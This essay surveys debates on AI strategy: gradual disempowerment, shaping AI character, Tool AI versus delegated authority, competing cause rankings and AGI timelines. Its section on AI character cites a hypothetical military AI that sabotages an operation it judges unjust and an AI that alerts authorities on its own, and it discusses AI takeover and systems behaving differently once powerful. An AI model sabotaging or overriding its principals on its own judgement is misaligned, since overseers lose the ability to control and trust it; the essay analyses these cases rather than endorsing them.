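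Another critic, commenting in a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts the trend but expects a few owners or rulers to end up with most of the power. The commenter asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power if people still own the AI-run companies and can spend the profits as they like. A politician could also win votes by promising to feed people before building more computers. For everyone outside that small group, this outcome might be almost as bad, but people would still be making the choices. A co-author of the paper replies that the assumption of no AI rights may be the first to fail. AI systems that could legally own property could accumulate it without any human shareholder.

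Sceptics also argue that people with loyal AI systems could ask them what is going wrong and what to do about it. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post about the paper, one of the paper's authors responds by imagining several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat that serves it faithfully. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make threats that nobody can withdraw. The author is unsure which would happen, and says that much depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Private information would still limit what better diplomats could negotiate, but reliable inspection could remove some of those limits.

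Loyal advice may also be no wiser than the person who asks for it. Someone who doesn't want to question a cherished belief may get an assistant that leaves the belief alone. Another commenter on the paper accepts that if only 1 percent of people took good AI advice, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold. The commenter calls this a one-time loss, because those people could keep their influence afterwards. This is somewhat reassuring if the 1 percent are generous or willing to help the rest.

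The objections make it seem more likely that a few people will benefit than that no humans will. But they do not remove the underlying problem, which Zvi calls "Phase 2" in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Even after developers have solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse, people would have to keep control of a world where AI systems outperform them at almost everything.

### Shaping an AI's character

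However AI systems acquire influence, the results depend on how they then behave. MacAskill and Davidson define an AI system's character as the stable dispositions that shape how it handles ethically significant situations, such as how honest, obedient or cooperative it is. This definition includes systems that rigidly follow fixed rules, and it applies to the whole product, including the instructions and filters around the model.

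Developers write down the character they want a model to have. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a "model spec". To train a model to follow such a document, developers broadly collect or generate example conversations, have people or other AI systems judge which responses fit the document better, and adjust the model to make those responses more likely. They then add standing instructions and filters to correct some of what training missed. Testers look for situations in which the model departs from the document. Outsiders can read what the company is aiming for, but they need test results to know how close the model comes.

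Much of the debate is about whether AI systems should be obedient, following instructions except in rare cases, or ethical, acting on a fuller understanding of what is good for the user and society. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of an AI system that manages logistics for a large company and notices that a member of a doomsday cult is ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment from several suppliers. A system trained only to do its job would ignore the pattern, while one trained to be a good citizen would alert the authorities. In another of their examples, a military AI system of excellent character reasonably judges an operation to be unjust and sabotages it. The president calls the system an ideological weapon, and the army buys a purely obedient model from a competitor, so the designers' good intentions end up making the army worse.

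In a variant of the military example, the system also follows clear rules about when it will help the armed forces. These rules are written with both main parties and tested in public. MacAskill and Davidson call the general approach compromise alignment. Developers would find out in advance what a broad coalition of powerful groups could accept, win their agreement, and let them verify that the system follows the agreed text. Rival states could negotiate such a text too. If country B could confirm that country A's AI systems would refuse to depose B's government, B would have less reason to threaten A's data centres. The difficulty is verifying this, because inspectors would have to establish how a model would behave in a crisis that has never happened.

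MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that this effort may change very little. Competition will push companies towards whatever customers and armies want, and users can rewrite the instructions, split up a forbidden task or retrain an open model. An AI adviser might nudge a company to spend more on safety research, but its executives will still decide. MacAskill and Davidson reply that competition leaves room for variety, as the differences between Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok show. A constitutional crisis is so rare that no customer chooses an assistant for how it would behave in one, so a company can design that behaviour well at almost no cost. Early choices may also last, because people will come to expect what they are used to, and each generation of AI systems helps to build the next. These replies are most persuasive for rare emergencies and weaker where better behaviour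 would lose sales every day.

### Influence without office

An AI assistant with no official role can still affect an election or a law, because millions of people consult it and even a slight bias reaches all of them. MacAskill and Davidson point out that someone who asks how to vote often has only weak views about the answer, or even about how to think it through, and would be content with many different replies. The assistant's habits then determine which of those replies the person gets.

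Human advisers have biases too, but these vary from person to person and many cancel out, whereas copies of one model share the same biases. Millions of people might ask the same model whether AI systems can suffer, for example, and its answers might influence whether legislatures later give AI systems rights. The model might also draft the bill and summarise it for the members who vote on it.

Shared dispositions can be safer or more dangerous depending on how the institution makes decisions. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and did not report it as an attack. Imagine a similar alarm that reaches 100 officers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of misjudging it. If a single mistaken report is enough to start a war, the chance of war is 63 percent. Replacing the officers with 100 copies of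 one model that has the same error rate reduces it to 1 percent, because all the copies are right or wrong together. But if one sound judgement is enough to prevent the war, the officers will almost certainly prevent it, while the copies will still fail 1 percent of the time. Using several different models in posts where a single refusal is enough to prevent disaster would restore some of the protection that human variety provides.

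### Whether AI should ever steer

Aguirre thinks that, at least for now, humanity should not build AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because such systems could take control of its future. He would instead build "Tool AI", which may be extremely capable but stays under meaningful human control. Governments would cap the computing power used to train and run a system. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while those who kept their systems limited would get legal protection. He expects Tool AI to deliver most of what people want from AI, including new medicines and faster science. Humanity might later build more sovereign systems, but only if it understood them, could govern them and had deliberately decided as a whole to build them.

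His proposal would let people correct mistakes. But developers can turn a capable tool into something close to an agent by adding software that acts on its answers, and they have a reason to do so because agents lose time waiting for people. His caps would limit how powerful the resulting system could be, if inspectors could enforce them. Tools that obey people also do not by themselves stop those people from seizing power.

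The case for delegating decisions to AI systems starts from the faults of human rulers. Voters choose leaders on little evidence of how they will behave in a crisis, whereas developers could test an AI system in thousands of simulated crises before giving it any authority. The system also need not have a family to enrich or a career to protect. *The Choice Transition* suggests a new way for rival states to coordinate, in which they jointly build and empower a system that they might trust to carry out an agreement. If a system were wiser and fairer than any available government, insisting on human control would lead to avoidable deaths.

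This argument depends almost entirely on knowing that the system is trustworthy. A system may behave differently once it has real power, as people do, and simulations cannot rule that out. Whoever writes its constitution also has enormous influence over everybody else, which is close to what Lewis feared. Some people would object even to a perfect system, because they also value governing themselves.

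A middle position is to give AI systems only authority that people can take back. Many democracies already do this with interest rates, which a central bank sets under a law that the legislature can change. Suppose that an AI system has an 80 percent chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 20 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm a year. Ten years of irrevocable authority would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 units on average. If reviewers would detect and remove a harmful system after two years, the value rises to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 72. If removal works only half the time, the value is 56. The power to revoke authority helps little when the harm comes all at once, so launching nuclear weapons would be a poor candidate for even a trial delegation.

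A legal right to withdraw authority from an AI system can outlast the practical ability to do so. To keep that ability, people reviewing the system's decisions need evidence it did not choose for them, someone other than the system has to control the means of switching it off, and people must still be able to do the job. If a country hands its air traffic control to AI and stops training controllers, and 5 percent of the existing ones retire each year, fewer than half are left after 14 years. A country would save money every year by not keeping trained people in reserve, so rival countries might need an agreement to stay able to take control back from AI, with inspectors who check that human controllers can still do the work.

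## Rival rankings and what they turn on

Money spent on keeping human air traffic controllers in practice cannot also pay for treaty inspectors or better fact-checkers, so someone has to decide what comes first. Published rankings differ widely. Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it comes from different guesses about when AI will become powerful and what other people will do before then.

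### AI as the strongest lever

Lukas Gloor puts AI first in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay for people who want to improve the long-run future and particularly to reduce suffering. He expects the far future to contain much more suffering than the next few decades, especially if civilisation spreads into space. Nobody can predict that future in detail, so he looks for things that last and can still respond to events, as institutions sometimes do. The founders of the League of Nations failed to prevent the Second World War but influenced the United Nations, which still matters.

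Gloor thinks a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than human experts at nearly everything, would influence the future more than any institution. Its goals would plausibly be more stable than a constitution, and it might control the future for millions of years. It would also use more of the universe's matter and energy than anything else, so the stakes would be highest. In a world without superintelligence, the good that people do now would fade as societies changed. Gloor wants people to choose projects by their effect on futures that AI shapes, but he doesn't conclude that everyone should do technical research on AI.

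Magnus Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, replies to Gloor point by point. He thinks the argument depends on one system taking control and preserving a single goal, which he considers very unlikely. An agent needs machines and energy as well as intelligence, and both are hard to improve quickly. Most machines already reach 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double only a couple more times. Vinding also cites Robin Hanson's argument that competition would change the values even of AI systems built to preserve their values. He adds that people with advanced tools could settle space just as fast, and cause just as much suffering, without any AI taking over.

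He adds that likely outcomes with moderate stakes may deserve more effort than unlikely ones with enormous stakes. The comparison is

value of effort = (chance of the scenario) × (change in the chance of a good outcome) × (stakes)

If control by a single AI system has a 5 percent chance and stakes of 1,000 units, and effort could improve the odds of a good outcome by 1 percentage point, that effort is worth 0.5 units. If expansion led by people has a 60 percent chance and stakes of 100 units, and effort could improve the odds by 2 points, that effort is worth 1.2 units. But if the chance of control by one system is 15 percent instead, effort on AI is worth 1.5 units, more than effort on expansion. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones.

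Progress in AI has weakened part of Vinding's case. He doubted that learning by trial and error would bring machines much closer to the full range of human abilities, but general models now lead a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. His doubts about a single ruler have held up better, since several companies have systems of similar strength. Vinding and Gloor also differ fairly little in practice. Vinding accepts that Gloor's scenario may deserve significant priority, though not more than everything else, and supports nearly all of Gloor's proposals, such as spreading concern for suffering.

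### How many people should build helpful tools

In 2025, Forethought's Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt proposed that perhaps 30 percent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on useful AI applications, and that the share could easily pass half once these applications become very important. As AI systems do more of the world's thinking, someone who directs even a little of it well may achieve more than someone who does the same work by hand. Hardly anyone was working on these applications when they wrote. Many people can also build tools in parallel, whereas campaigners often compete for influence over the same few political decisions.

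80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* is more cautious. The organisation, which gives career advice, would like a few hundred people to work on such tools but ranks the area below its top problems. It sees great promise in the work, but says nobody yet knows which projects will help, some could do harm, and there are few jobs. It recommends the area mainly to entrepreneurial people with good judgement about what to build.

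These positions are closer than they look. If 3,000 people work on existential risk, 30 percent is 900, while 80,000 Hours' figure is a few hundred. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also include tools aimed at particular dangers, such as automated alignment research and systems that screen for dangerous pathogens, which 80,000 Hours treats separately. Neither number comes from a model. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how fast to expand an immature field, which 80,000 Hours says it may be underrating.

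### Smarter people as a neglected bet

Benson-Tilsen puts a halt to AGI development first and human intelligence amplification close behind. In the *FAQ*, he asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the 3rd on amplification. His question has a simple mathematical version. If every doubling of a field adds the same benefit, then

value of one more person ∝ importance of the field ÷ number of people in it

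By this rule, the third person working on amplification does as much good as the 3,000th working on AI safety if amplification is a thousandth as important. But the rule is least reliable for tiny fields. Three people can't run the stem-cell laboratories that stronger methods would require, so the third may achieve little until many more join.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks that funders may each be right to rank AI safety first but make a collective mistake if they all act on that ranking, because nobody then pays for the second-best option. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he complains that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* calls for work that would help if AGI arrives in 20 or 50 years as well.

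Readers of *New cause area*, a short post that makes the case for amplification, suggested two alternatives. One wrote that reducing lead poisoning raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. The post's author welcomed this but wants more people of exceptional ability, and points out that a society can remove lead only once. The other reader would make AI safe first and then use it to develop amplification quickly. This order makes sense if people can solve alignment without amplification. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is so hard that they probably can't, which explains much of his ranking. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he also gives reasons to doubt that ranking, listing ways that amplification might increase the risk from AGI.

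### Institutions and present harms

Other critics object to ranking future technologies at all while existing ones are doing harm. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that talk of AGI turns a political decision about what to build into a prediction that everyone must plan around.

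They also object to the arithmetic, in which even a 1 percent chance of extinction, multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people, outweighs any present injustice. The 1 percent is somebody's opinion, and the calculation can't account for people's rights. Such calculations may also neglect dangers that take many steps to unfold. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, a weakened democracy could fail to coordinate, and that failure could leave a society unable to deal with a catastrophe. If each of these three steps had a 30 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 2.7 percent chance, which is too large to ignore.

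Loi and colleagues would work on methods for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights, and would investigate data centres, discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI. They also test systems in local settings. During elections in Germany and Switzerland, AlgorithmWatch found that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. Cremer and Kemp also object that a small group of experts judges which risks are acceptable. They add that the dominant approach to existential risk suits elites who contribute to the danger.

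These criticisms count most against rankings like Gloor's, which depend on enormous numbers of future beings. They count less against work to prevent a coup or a war in the 2030s, because either would matter greatly to people already alive. But the critics are right that institutions largely determine what a tool does. An AI auditor can hardly hold a ministry to account if no court or parliament can make the ministry open its records. Loi and colleagues go too far in describing the two perspectives as structurally at odds, because a funder can rule out projects that violate rights, reserve money to address present harms and still prepare for later dangers.

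### Which change comes first

Every ranking assumes something about the world in which a technology will arrive. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) asks which large change AI will cause first, because each change affects who has power and which tools are available when the next one comes. It compares three possible paths:

- In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress. Today's institutions then suddenly face superintelligence, so the best preparation is to get ready to automate safety research and perhaps to plan a coordinated slowdown.
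- In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents first spread through business and science. People learn to handle them by trial and error, but many lose their jobs, a few become extremely rich, and governments may struggle to keep up. Keeping power balanced becomes more urgent.
- In "epistemics first", AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it does large tasks independently. Ambitious plans for cooperation become more realistic.

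Forethought would generally prefer better judgement to come early because it could help with everything afterwards. If a society faces an economic upheaval, then a military one, then superintelligence, and each has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster, the society has a 51 percent chance of getting through all three. Better judgement that cut the risk of each later upheaval to 15 percent would raise that chance to 61 percent if it came before all three, but only to 54 percent if it came just before the last. Putting economic growth first is more of a gamble, because it could leave people richer and more experienced with AI, or it could leave them with mass unemployment, secretive elites and new weapons.

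Bad tools also have a larger effect when they are adopted first. If AI advisers mislead people and raise each risk to 25 percent, a society that adopts them at the start has only a 42 percent chance of getting through. The case for epistemics first therefore depends on checking that the tools improve judgement. Wide use is no evidence that they do. The newsletter version of the article, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, says that about a billion people were using chatbots at least weekly roughly three years after ChatGPT's launch, but nobody has shown that they make better collective choices as a result.

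People today may also be better able to influence the earliest change, whichever it is. They can predict it more reliably than later ones, and nobody in the future can go back and improve it. By the time later changes arrive, more people will be paying attention to AI, and they may have large amounts of AI labour to help them.

Someone could still focus entirely on AGI, betting that it will arrive before much else has changed. They might also expect to have unusual influence in that case, because so few others would be prepared. Forethought doubts both points. Technologies rarely jump far ahead of their predecessors, and current systems already seem close to being able to transform other parts of life. Forethought also finds the proposals for coping with a sudden explosion underwhelming.

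The paths can overlap. By late 2026, chatbots were already shaping what people read while AI was speeding up AI research. The three changes may therefore come too close together for anyone to use the first to prepare for the second. Forethought is more confident that the order matters than that its own answer is right.

### Early access for the few

Tools that improve judgement might mainly help those who get them first. 80,000 Hours accepts that a group with superior forecasting or negotiation tools could outmanoeuvre everyone else and, in the extreme case, seize power. But it argues that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failures to cooperate. It also wants developers to make the tools widely accessible and to help key institutions use them, since powerful people will otherwise get better versions first.

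The rarity of malice is only modestly reassuring, because one ambitious group may be enough to do harm, and people who seek power are probably overrepresented among those who get early access. An early lead could also grow. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) warns that whoever has the best tools might use them to gain money and political influence, then use those to stay ahead.

This danger varies from tool to tool. A private forecast is most valuable when rivals don't have it, so giving a forecasting company more money could well widen the gap between those with access and those without. A system for verifying treaties is harder for one side to keep for itself, because it is useful only if both sides trust it. A public fact-checker loses much of its value if hardly anyone can use it. A funder worried about early access could therefore favour tools that work by being shared,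 and pay for legislatures, courts and opposition parties to use the rest.

### Whether to wait for cheaper tools

Even a funder convinced that these tools matter might prefer to wait. As AI takes over research and software development, anyone with enough computing power may be able to build excellent tools quickly, which would make today's slow, expensive work look wasteful. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that it is sometimes best to wait and do a job cheaply later.

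Waiting also delays a tool's benefits. Suppose a tool costs 10 units to build now but would cost 1 unit in two years. Paying the extra 9 units is worthwhile only if the tool would do more than 4.5 units of good in each of those years. It could easily do that much if important decisions fall within the two years, but it may not if they come later. Tools also don't appear as soon as they become possible. The technology behind the main COVID-19 vaccines was proven in the mid-2000s, as 80,000 Hours notes, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic.

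Forethought thinks the main obstacle has already shifted from weak AI models to a lack of effort. Two years before it wrote, the models were too weak for many tools, but they could now support a number of very useful ones that nobody has built. Once AI does most of the building, the obstacles will be paying for computing power, getting people to trust the right tools and knowing whether the tools are right. The claim that later AI will make these tools easy to develop is therefore plausible for the software but much weaker for computing power, trust and accuracy.

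Trust is difficult to speed up because people trust a tool more once it is widely used, and a mediocre early tool might keep its position by recommending itself over better rivals. This could be a reason for careful people to hold back, but Forethought replies that some tool will gain a first-mover advantage anyway, and that it would be bad if the people most worried about misplaced trust stayed out. That seems right, as long as independent testers can expose a bad tool even after it becomes popular.

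Other work will move at a human pace however capable AI becomes. A project that needs five years of records about real decisions will take at least five years, whether an AI system or a person analyses them, so it is still worth collecting those records now. It is also worth persuading governments, large philanthropic funders and AI companies to set aside computing power, because they may be the only ones able to afford the best versions of the technology.

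The best first step depends on the tool. Forecasting already attracts investors, and accurate systems can be recognised by their results, so the most useful contribution may be to train models only on old text, which can then be used to test forecasting methods. Tools that track misinformation are more urgent. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement, which responsible organisations tend to have, but later it may take only computing power, which propagandists can also buy.

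AI for philosophy and other conceptual research needs a different kind of preparation, because there are no agreed answers against which to check a persuasive system. Forethought fears that people could therefore make enormous mistakes, such as handing the universe to digital minds that feel nothing, or mistreating ones that do. It wants researchers to work out now what it means for such a tool to be reliable. Organisations too small to build the tools could publish evaluations of them, which is cheaper and would put pressure on larger developers.

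One argument for waiting is that nearly everything can be left to a superintelligence once it is aligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse, as quoted by Loi and colleagues, reply in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some challenges will arise before superintelligence can help, and that some solutions need an early start. One challenge they list is a takeover by the people who control the AI. Everyone else would then be relying on advice from an AI controlled by the people who had taken over.

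### When the choices might close

How much each of these arguments matters depends on how long the important decisions stay open. If a technology takes 10 years to develop and its users then need 25 years to grow up, it will help only with decisions still open in 35 years, around 2061. Two widely cited forecasts seem to disagree completely about whether any important decisions will still be open then.

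AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI system that programs so well that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In its newest update, delayed from the second quarter, AI Futures Project says its forecasts have moved slightly earlier again and it has improved its model and evidence.

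The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers a much harder milestone. To count as AGI, a system must outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts give a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

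The dates 2028 and 2050 therefore refer to different milestones. An AI company could stop needing programmers long before AI can do every lawyer's or manager's work cheaply. But the definitions probably don't explain the whole 22-year gap, since anyone who expects automated programming to greatly speed up AI research would expect a shorter one.

The expert median of 2050 is also easy to misread because it leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 to account for this gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers. The forecasts are also about what a panel will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after a critic found an error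 in how it had presented a question of this type, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Neither group's record settles the matter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on three well-known tests, which is a reason to expect AGI somewhat before their stated dates. On the other side, Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in about three months. The original AI Futures model also relied on METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks AI can complete, and those measurements are now near their limit. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a forecast in between from Metaculus, where forecasters in February 2026 gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033, though their definition requires general robotic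 skills and leaves out the ability to carry out long projects.

A simple model shows what such differences do to a ranking. If the important choices have the same chance of closing in every year, and an even chance of closing within m years, the chance that they are still open after T years is

0.5^(T/m)

Suppose a negotiation tool is ready in 2 years and worth 1 unit if it arrives in time, while an enhancement programme takes 35 years and is worth 10. If m is 3, the tool is worth 0.63 units on average and the programme only 0.003. If m is 10, they are almost equal, at 0.87 and 0.88. If m is 30, which is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute's numbers imply, the tool is worth 0.95 units and the programme 4.5. Giving equal weight to 3 and 30 years makes the tool worth about 0.8 units and the programme 2.2. Uncertainty therefore favours slow technologies with large benefits, as Benson-Tilsen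 argues. But the tenfold benefit is invented, and the programme would be worth less than the tool under this equal weighting if enhanced people had only a one in three chance of solving the problem.

The arrival of AGI might not be the deadline for these choices, either. People could keep authority over AI systems for decades, or a treaty could delay AGI while enhanced children grow up. A dictator with automated police could also take away people's ability to choose before AGI arrives. Benson-Tilsen adds that if AGI is five years away, there may be little anyone can do unless alignment turns out to be easy. If he is right, the shortest timelines deserve less weight than their probability alone suggests.

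### The technologies side by side

The table scores nine technologies on the five tests for setting priorities. A "high" in any column is a reason to spend more to get the technology sooner. "Ready in time" is high if the technology works now or could within about three years, and low if it is probably more than 20 years away.

| Technology | Size of effect | Confidence that it is good | Ready in time | Gain from extra effort | Neglect | Main reason |
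|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tools | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Low | AI systems already match skilled humans on short-run questions, and investors are paying for more |
| Tools for checking claims | Medium | Medium | High | High | High | Current models could support useful versions that few people are building, but a biased one might win lasting trust |
| Persuasion tools | Medium | Low | High | Low | Low | They can promote falsehoods about as well as truths, though much of the effect fades |
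| Mediation and negotiation tools | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Trials have helped small groups agree, but rivals also need a reason to comply |
| Verification of agreements | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | It could make a slowdown or arms limit enforceable, but it spreads its benefits too widely to attract much private money |
| Surveillance and automated force | High | Low | High | Low | Low | Governments already buy them, and they remove people who could refuse an order |
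| Genetic enhancement | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Strong methods do not exist yet, and the children then have to grow up |
| Whole brain emulation | High | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | It will probably come after AGI, and its owners could copy or abuse minds |
| AI agents | High | Low | High | Low | Low | Companies already spend vast sums on them, and control over them is unsettled |

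Most of these scores are judgements. The "Ready in time" scores have the firmest basis, because working versions of forecasting, persuasion, mediation, surveillance and agents already exist, and any technology that works through children must wait for them to grow up. The neglect scores draw on visible spending and on what people in each field report, but nobody has counted the money and staff for all nine. The scores for size, confidence and the gain from extra effort are judgements in every row, even where experiments inform them. For example, a trial with a few hundred groups shows that a mediator can help strangers agree, but not whether it could help two nuclear powers.

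Adding up the scores in each row would be a mistake. Surveillance has a large effect and exists today, but both are reasons for alarm if the effect is likely to be bad. The timing scores also depend on forecasts of how long the important choices will stay open. Someone who expects them to stay open until the 2060s could reasonably raise genetic enhancement to medium, and someone who expects them to close by 2030 might lower verification to low.

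Even if speeding up a technology scores low, there can be a strong case for influencing how people build and use it. Gloor's argument concerns the goals a powerful AI system will have, so it gives no reason to build one sooner. Work on the character of AI agents, audits for hidden loyalties and laws that limit police surveillance could therefore rank high, even though speeding up agents and surveillance scores badly. Much of the accountability work that Loi and colleagues recommend also influences how technology is built and used, and it can start with systems that governments and companies already use.
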